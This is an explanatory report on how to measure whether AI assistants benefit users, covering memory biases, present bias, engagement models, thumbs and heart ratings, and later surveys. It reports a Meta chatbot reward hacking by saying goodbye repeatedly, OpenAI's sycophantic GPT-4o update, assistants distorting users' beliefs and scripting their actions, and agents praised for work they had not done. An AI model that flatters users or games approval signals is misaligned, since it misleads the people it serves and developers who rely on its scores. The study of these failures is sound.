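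Timing may have contributed. Smith and colleagues cite older research in which people gave more weight to recent information when they judged without delay. Their own workers scored the chatbot immediately after its last reply, while the users in the search study first reread the conversation from the beginning. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the workers who read the film dialogues also went back over earlier replies before judging.

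How people remember a conversation may also depend on whether they think it is over. In a 1991 study by Fredrickson, which Fredrickson and Kahneman summarise, pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Among those who believed they would not continue, feelings during the last session closely matched opinions of the whole relationship. This match disappeared among those who expected to talk again on another day, although the last session was just as recent. A user who closes a chat may feel that the conversation is finished, or may expect to resume it tomorrow.

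None of the three dialogue studies kept the same replies and changed only their order, which would have separated the effect of position from that of content. They are also weak evidence about current assistants, because two had people play the assistant and the third used small, early chatbots. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used more recent material in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, which has 6,474 assistant turns from conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill, rated by the 90 users who took part. They suggest that a few key turns may dominate the final experience, but they offer this as a reason to study single turns. Their benchmark predicts the score of each turn and doesn't test how the turns combine into a judgment of the whole conversation.

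In the search study, Chu and colleagues also had three outsiders rate each dialogue on the same five-point scale the users had used. The median of the outsiders' scores matched the user's own score for only 33% of dialogues and 39% of single turns. A plain average of the outsiders' turn ratings correctly predicted which dialogue a user had preferred 66.5% of the time, 20 percentage points less often than an average of the user's own turn ratings. Users often disagreed with the outsiders about whether an answer was too short or too long.

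### What an end-of-chat score would reward

Suppose a developer asks users for a single score when they close a chat and trains an assistant to raise it. The score would probably depend very little on the chat's duration. A long conversation that helped throughout would score about the same as a short one of the same quality. This avoids one fault of total utility, which can reward an assistant for keeping a user slightly amused for hours. But it also discourages replies that are useful and a little dull. If the assistant finds the error in a user's program and then spends two turns explaining how to avoid it next time, those turns may lower the score even though they help the user.

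An assistant could also raise its score with one striking moment, such as a joke or an unusually warm compliment. If endings carry extra weight, it could score higher by putting anything unwelcome in the middle. In the quarrel, a suggestion to wait until morning would lower the score less if it came before the blistering draft than after it. The evidence for this second prediction is more mixed, given the search dialogues and the strangers who expected to meet again. Still, training can exploit a tendency that is weak in any one person, because it adjusts the assistant to whatever raises average scores over many conversations. Models trained on users' approval have learned to say goodbye more often.

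The students in the cold-water experiment got nothing from the water except a memory, so it made sense to compare that memory with how the experience had felt. People usually want something from a chat, so an end-of-chat score may accurately summarize the conversation and still leave out most of its value, which comes later.

Extending these findings from one chat to months of use is an even larger step. The experiences in these experiments lasted from under half a minute to a few hours, and most were unpleasant. Fredrickson and Kahneman urge caution about episodes that last days or months, because people adapt. They ask whether a prisoner who finds each year easier than the last will remember a longer sentence as milder. Similarly, a user of an assistant may stop noticing help that impressed her in the first week, or get used to faults that once annoyed her.

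Months of use also have no obvious end. If a survey arrives on a Tuesday, Monday's chat is the most recent one, but a user who expects to be back on Wednesday has no reason to treat it as the end. Users decide for themselves when to start and stop, often several times a day and sometimes against a plan they made that morning, whereas in the laboratory the experimenter decided when each experience started and stopped.

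## Choice experiments on present bias, forecasting errors and regret

When a user opens an assistant for the second time in a day, the log is evidence of her decision utility at that moment, but not of her feelings. It also doesn't show which alternatives she considered, or whether she would have made the same choice that morning. If she planned to stay away and then opened the app, her plan and her action imply conflicting decision utilities for the same visit.

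### A finished essay, today or tomorrow

Economists often describe such reversals with a model that David Laibson used in 1997. A person values a series of outcomes, starting now, at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is utility in the current period, u₁ is utility in the next period, and so on. The ordinary discount factor δ applies once for each period of delay, while the present-bias factor β applies only once to all future utility. There is no present bias when β = 1, and lower values mean stronger bias.

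Suppose an assistant offers to write a student's essay. The finished essay is worth 5 to him as soon as he has it, but he misses practice that would have given him skill worth 8 next month. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1.

| When he decides | His calculation | His choice |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 | Take the essay |
| A day ahead | 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5 | Decline it |

A day ahead, the benefit and the cost both lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and the cost stays larger. On the day, β shrinks only the cost, so the choice reverses if β is below 5/8. A student with a β of 0.7 declines both times, and one for whom the essay is worth 9 accepts both times.

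The log of the accepted essay doesn't record the earlier plan, so it looks the same as the log of a student with no present bias who loses only 3 by skipping the practice.

A student who wakes up with a fever may sensibly take help he had meant to refuse, so a change of plan doesn't prove present bias. Economists therefore look for people who try to restrict themselves in advance. If the student foresees what he will do tomorrow, he should be willing to give up as much as 1.5 units today to make the assistant refuse him, but he will see no reason to do so if he wrongly expects to keep to his plan.

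### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) offered people both a reward for reducing their screen time and a way to limit it themselves. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

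A random quarter of participants learned that, three weeks later, they would start to earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use. While the payments lasted, they used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than the others. They still used them 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Lower use in one period led to lower use in the next, which is how economists define a habit.

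Separately, a random 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day, but weren't paid to do so. The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day (16%) over twelve weeks, and 78% of the group still had limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, though someone with no self-control problem has little reason to pay for limits on his own app use.

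From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use. Their model replaces β with a momentary temptation that people ignore when they plan ahead. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24 minutes a day, which they assume removed all the temptation. They then add the effect of habit, estimating that each extra minute of daily use eventually leads to about half a minute more, which adds another quarter of a minute, and so on. This brings the 24 minutes to 48, or 31% of the 153 minutes of daily use.

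The evidence for this doubling is weaker than the evidence for the first 24 minutes. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. However, most of their alternative assumptions give estimates above 31%. The surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and the researchers expect the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. About half the time saved by the limits went to other apps on the phone.

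The limits let the researchers compare what a person decides today about tomorrow with what that person does when tomorrow comes. A difference doesn't establish which choice serves the person better, so the researchers also asked participants how they felt. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain that came mainly from better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

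In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people differ. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, beyond anything they pay. So people can use a product more than they want to and still be much better off for having it.

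### What session length can hide

A company might respond that it only wants to give people what they want, and that their behaviour is the best guide to that. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, but which observes only how long they stay.

In the model, a user consumes a stream of items such as posts or videos. After each item, an impulsive "system 1" carries the user straight on to the next with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's *moreishness*. Otherwise, a forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to stay. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, system 2 is still interested in more with probability q. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W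 elsewhere.

A session therefore has a wanted part, with an average of 1/(1 − q) items, and an unwanted part, with an average of p/(1 − p). Each wanted item brings a net gain of v − W, and each unwanted one costs W. The expected length T and the expected welfare S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The following cases set W at 1.

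| Content | v | q | p | Items per session (T) | Welfare (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Each of the three changes lengthens the session from two items to five, so the platform records the same engagement. But one change more than doubles the user's welfare, and the other two reduce it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these two kinds of harm cover every case in which the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best available. Such content is either more moreish than the best available or holds users' interest for longer while giving less value per item.

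If a platform keeps raising p from the starting point, sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.8, where the average session has six items and the user gains nothing. Just above 0.8, she stops using the platform. The researchers suggest checking engagement against a small number of satisfaction surveys, and counting how many people come as well as how long they stay, because a falling number of users with longer and longer sessions is a warning sign.

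Some of this carries over to an assistant that people open with a task in mind. The developer still sees users' behaviour and not their welfare. Padding is an obvious risk, because an assistant that takes five turns to give an answer that would fit in one has longer sessions and less satisfied users. Moreishness probably matters less, because a user has to think of her next message and type it, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat a forced choice of what comes next as an interruption to system 1. However, they add that previews of further content can trigger system 1 again, and an assistant that ends each answer with a tempting offer supplies something like a preview.

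Other assumptions of the model fit AI assistants poorly. In the model, the items in the feed are independent draws from the same pool, but the turns of a task build on each other, and one good answer can end the session. A user who stays too long in the model loses only time, while the student's essay takes him a few minutes and leaves him without a skill. The user in the model also knows what a visit is worth on average, so she leaves if the platform gets bad enough. The student may not notice his loss until the exam, and may never connect it with the assistant.

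The model also leaves out habits, and habits could make return visits to an assistant particularly misleading. If the student can't write the next essay because he skipped the practice, he has a stronger reason to come back. Training on retention would then reward the assistant for this harm as well as for its help.

### Mistaken forecasts of feelings

Present bias can lead a person to act against a plan even when he knows how he will feel. He can also make a bad plan because he mispredicts his feelings. The review chapter *Affective Forecasting* divides these predictions into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong it will be and how long it will last.

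*Projection bias* means choosing as if one's future tastes will resemble today's. Allcott and colleagues could test for it because they announced the payments three weeks early. A participant who took account of habit would have started cutting down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. According to the model, someone who fully did so would have cut 16 minutes a day. In the second half of the waiting period, participants cut about 2. (The cut over the whole period was 5 minutes, but most of it came soon after the announcement, when preparing for the payments should have mattered least.)

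Yet participants correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they knew about the habit but acted as if they didn't. Similarly, the student may be able to explain that skills fade without practice and still assume he will be just as able to write next month's essay.

*Impact bias* is the tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) studied it in psychology students. Two weeks before an exam, the students predicted how happy they would be "in general" in the week after learning their grade, on a scale from 1 to 9. Most got a lower grade than they expected. Among these students, those who had answered the usual forecasting question had predicted a happiness of 4.4 if this happened, but they reported 6.4 a few days after getting the grade.

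The usual explanation for this error is that people think about the event and forget the rest of the week, and underestimate how quickly they will adapt. Levine and colleagues suspected that part of the error came from how people interpreted the question. Someone who has just imagined a bad grade may take "how happy will you feel?" to mean "how happy will you feel about the grade?" They asked other students about the grade first, then about their happiness in general. These students predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0, so their error was about two-thirds smaller.

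The researchers found much the same with the American presidential election of 2008. Students' predictions correlated at 0.89 with how happy they later said they felt about Barack Obama's victory, and at 0.30 with how happy they said they felt in general. In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of the people who answered a general question about a future election said they had understood it to be about the result.

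Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, psychologists who had done much of the original research, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). Levine and colleagues had also combined 84 earlier studies, and Wilson and Gilbert objected that this analysis left out contrary results, misclassified studies, pooled conditions designed to have opposite effects and miscoded some data. The two groups disagreed, for example, about whether a person who answers after two minutes is still reporting an immediate reaction.

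Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, using a version of an experiment that Gilbert and others published in 1998. People who read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story, and their average was 4.9 out of 9. Others read the whole story and rated how bad they felt. They averaged 4.3 if they answered immediately, 3.4 if they first answered questions about the writing, and 2.9 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video. The gap between 4.9 and 4.3 could be due to chance or to a small bias.

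Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood, but they disagree about how well people predict how they will feel while thinking about it. The user in the quarrel may be right that she will feel triumphant whenever she thinks of her message, but wrong about how much of the week she will spend thinking of it. Her total utility depends on how she feels throughout the week. A later survey about the message would remind her of it, so it may record a stronger feeling than she had for most of that time.

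Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) argues that forecasting errors can also lead people to undervalue work on problems that sufferers don't get used to, with mental illness and chronic pain the most likely examples. A user could make the same mistake when choosing between an assistant that amuses her and one that helps with chronic pain.

### How often choices follow predicted happiness

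*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) asked survey respondents which of two options they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. In one pair, a job paying $80,000 allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep, and a job paying $140,000 required unusual hours. Respondents usually said they would choose the option they thought would make them happier, so it would be wrong to conclude that people routinely choose against their own happiness.

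People sometimes chose the option they predicted would make them less happy. Benjamin and colleagues could partly explain these choices by the sense of purpose, control over life, family happiness or social status that people expected from that option, so such a choice need not be a mistake. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues later collected more than a million choices covering 126 aspects of well-being to estimate how much weight people give to each.

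This is a good reason not to treat every return visit as a lapse of self-control. A user who opens an assistant again probably expects it to help her, and she may be right. But the evidence is limited to hypothetical choices, which resemble the student's plan more than his decision with the finished essay in front of him. It also compares choices only with predicted happiness, and a person who follows a wrong prediction can end up less happy.

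### Regret before and after a choice

*Anticipated regret* is a person's expectation, before choosing, that she will later wish she had chosen differently. It can change the choice, as when the user imagines regretting her angry message the next morning and deletes it. The expectation can also be wrong. If she overestimates how badly she would feel if an apology went unanswered, she may never send one that would probably have ended the quarrel.

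*Experienced regret* comes afterwards, when she knows what happened, and depends partly on luck. Suppose an apology has an 80% chance of improving matters by 10 units and a 20% chance of making them worse by 10. The average gain is 6, so sending it is a good choice. But if a thousand people in her position send one, about 200 will have cause to regret it. The student has the opposite luck if his assistant-written essay earns a high mark. He may regret nothing, because he never finds out how well he would have learned to write.

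People can also regret a good choice even without bad luck. If the essay had been worth 10 to the student, that would have outweighed the later loss of 8, and he would have accepted the essay even when choosing a day ahead. But by the time he bears the loss, the benefit is in the past. If asked that week, he may say he wishes he had written the essay himself.

For similar reasons, Kleinberg and colleagues warn against designing a platform to minimise regretted use, because a user who never visits has no regretted use, and content that is more moreish may also be more valuable. With v at 5, and p and q both at 0.5, their formulas give an average session of three items, one of them unwanted, and a welfare of 7, compared with no unwanted items and a welfare of 4 at the starting point in the table. In the screen-time experiment, more than half of the participants said they used their phones too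 much, but only 19% said their phones made their lives worse.

Regret is more informative when there is a comparison group. If users who receive an angry draft regret the outcome more often than similar users whom the assistant advises to wait, luck is unlikely to explain the difference, although the relief of sending the message still counts in the draft's favour. There was no comparison group for the conversations in which users told Claude that they regretted their messages.

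## Feedback logs and what a thumbs rating on one answer measures

Most users who regret following an assistant's advice never return to the chat to say so, and most who are content with an answer close the window without rating it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that 372 professional developers using a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give this kind of feedback.

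### Who votes, when, and on what knowledge

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that the few users who vote are mostly those with strong feelings about an answer. It cites earlier work in which a plain average of such votes could miss a system's true quality by 40 to 50 percentage points. In the paper's own tests, which used simulated votes, statistical corrections that started from little outside knowledge still missed by 22 to 33 points.

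A hypothetical example shows how such errors arise. Suppose 10,000 users ask an assistant whether to send an angry message, and it advises them to wait. Another 10,000 ask the same question, and it tells them that their anger is justified and their message is excellent. In both groups, 1% of the users who are pleased with the answer vote it up, 5% of those who are annoyed by it vote it down, and those who are indifferent don't vote.

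| | Advice to wait | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 4,000 | 9,900 |
| Indifferent | 4,000 | 0 |
| Annoyed | 2,000 | 100 |
| Thumbs up | 40 | 99 |
| Thumbs down | 100 | 5 |
| Thumbs up as a share of votes | 29% | 95% |
| Better off a month later | 7,000 | 3,000 |

The advice to wait pleases twice as many people as it annoys, but it gets more down votes than up votes because annoyed users are more likely to vote. If everyone with an opinion voted, its share of thumbs up would rise from 29% to 67%, but flattery would still score higher, at 99%. Correcting for who votes gives a better estimate of how users felt when they read the answer, but it doesn't show that 4,000 more of them would have been better off with the advice to wait.

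The vote also depends on what the user knows at the time. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer he doesn't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. The vote may also be about something other than the answer. In the quarrel, a thumbs up could express the user's relief at having someone on her side, or her own opinion of her friend, which the draft repeats.

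National Review quotes a study of ChatGPT in which users rated messages that asked for information or advice higher than other messages. Ratings could therefore rise with no change to the model if users start to ask more questions and request fewer drafts.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on heart reactions from Meta AI users and then tested it with the public. To leave a heart, users press and hold a reply and then select it. They do this for about 0.1% of replies, mostly in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often as a warm way to end a conversation.

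The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to stay. They compared users' first-day votes with whether those users were active in their second week, controlling for first-day usage. A 10-percentage-point higher share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

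These links are modest. If half of a group would have stayed, 8% higher odds would raise that to 52%. The links may not be causal, since a person who likes the chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back. A difference of 10 percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts. The largest gain in the study was 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02% even if hearts caused people to stay.

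Next, the researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so a useful answer that nobody voted on had the same label as a bad one. The model was very good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

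They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score, which a second reward model had learned from expert raters, and 0.3 on a safety score. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies with "bye" |
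|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well beyond chance, while the 9.7% gain has a margin of error from under 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but a reward model's score has no natural zero, so percentages of it are hard to interpret. In the standard formula for such models, a score gap of 0.25 means a rater would prefer the reply from the version without hearts about 56% of the time.

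The chatbot learned to say goodbye because replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart in the training data. Users give hearts when they are leaving anyway, but the reward model scored replies higher for containing the word. Per million replies, the version with the strongest weighting got about 280 more hearts and produced 20,800 more replies with "bye". It said goodbye again and again to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended replies with a question roughly half as often as the original did. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without achieving what the score stands for.

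A user who leaves a heart at the end of a chat may be rating the whole conversation, which is closer to remembered utility than to an opinion of the last reply. If so, training that assigns the heart to the last reply, which may be only a goodbye, rewards that reply for the whole conversation before it.

Otherwise the main change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also gave justified refusals lower scores, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score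 to offset this.

They also tested whether votes from unconnected conversations can teach a model to rank two replies to the same request, which is what training needs. They took an existing set of paired comparisons, kept one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on what remained. It was only about 3% less accurate than a model trained on the full pairs. But the test doesn't account for who chooses to vote, because every reply in it had a label, whereas 99.9% of replies in the live chatbot had no heart.

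Other developers have used votes more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a series of chat models whose developers tried many user signals. They kept two, the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation and the predicted chance of a thumbs up, and used them only to select examples for further training. In their view, how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

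### Two explanations for the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined a reward based on thumbs data with several other changes, so it is weaker evidence of the effect of votes alone than Meta's comparison is. OpenAI published two explanations of why the model became sycophantic, or too eager to please.

In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, it described the mechanism, explaining that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they had weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

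Both explanations may be right, but they call for different fixes. If the problem was timing, a developer should ask users later, and OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If it was dilution, a developer has to watch the balance among rewards, whatever each one measures. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward and the rest on the thumbs reward, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points. If the primary reward's weight drops to 60% and neither reward changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.2.

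Meta's results fit the second account. As the weight on hearts rose to 0.3, helpfulness went from 70% of the total weight to 54%, and the helpfulness score fell. (The fit is loose, because Meta trained for each goal on a different set of prompts.)

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI called the candidate for the update HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

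Preferences and return visits thus agreed with each other, but neither revealed the problem. Their agreement was little evidence that all was well, since a user who enjoys being agreed with will tend to vote for the agreeable reply and come back. Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations, while OpenAI's tried to prolong them. Training on approval seems to make a chatbot warmer, but it has no fixed effect on how long people stay.

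### Half a million rated conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues examined votes alongside what had happened in the conversation. They analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, a separate set from the one in which they counted regretted messages. They used an AI classifier to detect three kinds of risk. The assistant might distort a user's beliefs (for example, by confirming that relatives are spying on the user), value judgments (by pronouncing the user's partner "toxic") or actions (by scripting every message the user sends).

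Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three had a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations as a whole. The researchers found the same pattern across topics, so the difference isn't just due to people rating conversations about relationships more kindly than those about software.

They then picked out conversations with signs that the distortion had really happened. Ratings were still above the baseline where users had adopted false beliefs, but substantially below it where users had made judgments or taken actions against their own values.

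This is probably because people who believe something false don't know it and so have nothing to complain about, while people who have sent the wrong message often find out. But the low ratings in the second group are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often recognises these cases by expressions of regret and so selects people who have already said they are unhappy. The finding therefore isn't evidence that users generally vote a conversation down after its advice turns out badly.

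The user in the quarrel could appear on either side of the baseline, depending on when she votes. A thumbs up given while she reads the draft counts among the approving votes on risky conversations. If she waits until the next morning, after telling Claude that she wishes she had never sent it, she will probably give the same draft a thumbs down, which is close to a hindsight rating.

Sharma and colleagues state two main limits. Users vote on whole conversations, so a vote doesn't show whether they liked the script, the sympathy or something else. The data also has no counterfactual answers, so nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that encouraged her to use her own judgment. People who ask for a verdict may vote generously whatever reply they get. A later experiment on flattering advice did assign the replies at random. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings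 may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, in which case a delay would not change the vote.

They also tested whether a reward model favours replies that take over a user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts that invite the assistant to do this, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to select the best. Stronger selection barely changed how often replies took over the user's judgment. So this reward model did not favour such replies as strongly as the raw votes would suggest, but it did not screen them out either.

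The share of rated conversations with these risks grew during the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not determine why. One possible explanation they suggest is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people vote to report one, so emotional or personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. If so, thumbs ratings would measure competence less and approval more as models improve, even if users' habits stay the same.

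### What users write when they don't vote

A user who doesn't click a thumb may still type "no, I meant the other file". Such messages are a form of *implicit feedback*, a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that a user gives without being asked for a rating. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of every message that followed an answer in the coding logs. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% were positive. Together, these were more than 13 times as common as thumbs votes.

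Votes and the tone of users' messages mostly agreed, though only 32 turns had both a vote and a clearly positive or negative message. Tone only weakly predicted return visits, with a correlation of 0.15 between a developer's average sentiment over four weeks and whether they used the assistant in the next four. Negative conversations lasted about ten turns, positive ones six and neutral ones four, so among these users a long session was more often a sign of trouble than of enjoyment. A third of conversations had only one message, so there was no follow-up to show whether the user had got what they wanted or given up.

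People don't always agree on how to read such logs. The two researchers who checked a sample of the coding messages reached a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that annotators in a large study of ChatGPT reached only 0.13 when they judged the quality of interactions.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 public conversations message by message. After the first few turns, most user messages contained some feedback, nearly all of it negative. Users rephrased the request, asked for missing detail, or pointed out a mistake, sometimes correcting it. In a larger sample, the assistant refused a request in fewer than 3% of cases, and refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so the complaints seem to be mainly about poor answers.

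Praise was rare and harder to trust. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. In one of the two collections, many came from users who were trying to make the model break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would also reward some replies that broke those rules.

Training on this feedback gave mixed results. When Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna, a small model, by rewarding praised replies and penalising criticised ones from that collection, its score stayed at 6.09 on a test of short questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder test. They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies, either with the user's complaint in view or from scratch. Vicuna scored slightly higher on the short questions when trained on the rewrites that used the complaint (6.68 against 6.53), but lower on the harder test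 (24.5 against 28.7).

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) put much of the blame on the tests' reliance on AI judges. They had two models revise 1,000 real replies that users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% with it. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Yet when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Improvements in style seem to have influenced the judge's choices.

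The rates for real complaints are rough because the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human judgment (kappa 0.24). The check was much more reliable (kappa 0.81) in a companion experiment, where the researchers planted the errors and knew what a correct repair looked like. In that experiment, feedback that explained the repair raised the share of errors fixed by 9 percentage points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller. Feedback that only flagged an error, which is about as much as a thumbs down conveys, raised it by 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

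Some complaints would be misleading training data even if a model interpreted them correctly, because they reflect one user's needs. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan, the assistant should change his recipe, but it shouldn't learn to make everyone's pasta vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to anyone who asked the same question. A thumbs down from the pasta user would not record that he wanted a vegan recipe.

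### When a thumbs rating is informative

Votes are most useful when the user can see for herself that an answer has failed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a simple example in which a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the assistant replies with a whole sentence, and the user repeats the instruction. Code that won't run and a summary in the wrong language are similar. The user needs no special knowledge to spot the fault, and she would still see it as a fault a month later. OpenAI maintained that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, even while explaining the problems with its update.

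Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, shows that the results of training on user approval depend heavily on whether users can check the assistant's work. He trained small language models every night on the day's conversations with simulated users, using only those in which a separate model judged from the users' reactions that they approved. In an online shop, where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right, four of five models performed about as well as models trained on true outcomes for two weeks, but declined later. The fifth collapsed after training on one failed attempt that the user had politely given up on.

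In customer service, the simulated customers could not see the database the agent edited, and they thanked the agent for cancelling flights it had not cancelled. Their thanks were sincere and correctly interpreted, but 80% of the conversations selected for training were failures. The larger of the two models tested went from completing 23% of its test tasks to completing 4%. Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only if the user could check the result. Real customers may be less polite and larger models more robust, but neither difference would let customers see the database.

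As with the hidden database, a user often can't check an assistant's answer while she is looking at it. Examples include medical reassurance, a legal opinion and a reading of her friend's motives. Her vote on such an answer is evidence of whether it was clear and polite and whether she agreed with it.

Votes are more informative when a developer compares two versions of an assistant on randomly chosen groups of users. Because the groups contain the same mix of people and requests, a jump in thumbs down after a change is good evidence that something has broken. But random assignment doesn't equalise who decides to vote. In the invented example, 140 people voted on the advice to wait and 104 on the flattery, and they voted for different reasons. Random assignment also doesn't make approval a measure of benefit. In Meta's live test, the version with the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness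 score.

In the quarrel example, the developer might learn from a thumbs down that the assistant got the friend's name wrong or wrote a formal letter when the user wanted a text message. When she voted, the user could not have known whether she should have sent the message.

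## Later surveys and what people report days or weeks afterwards

A week after the quarrel, the user knows how her friend took the message. The main reason to survey her then is that she can take his reply and her own regret into account when she rates how well the assistant helped. But her rating also depends on how much of the chat she remembers and on her mood when the survey arrives, and the developer can't separate these influences from a single number.

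Suppose a user asks an assistant to help her draft a message to a friend. She would have rated the chat 8 out of 10 that night, but a week later she rates it 4. Her friend's reply may explain the whole drop, or she may have forgotten the parts of the chat that helped, or had a bad day at work. The developer can learn more by also asking whether she sent the draft, how her friend responded and whether she would send it again.

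The wording of a survey question matters as much as its timing. "Was that chat worth your time?" measures the remembered utility of one episode, while "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole?" measures a *life evaluation*, which also reflects her job, her health and her other friends. Neither question measures how she has felt from hour to hour.

### Recording how a day felt

In *experience sampling*, people report their feelings while they are having them. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used the method with 33,391 employed American adults. Their phones signalled at random waking moments, typically three times a day for several weeks. Each time, they answered "How do you feel right now?" by marking a point on a line from "Very bad" to "Very good".

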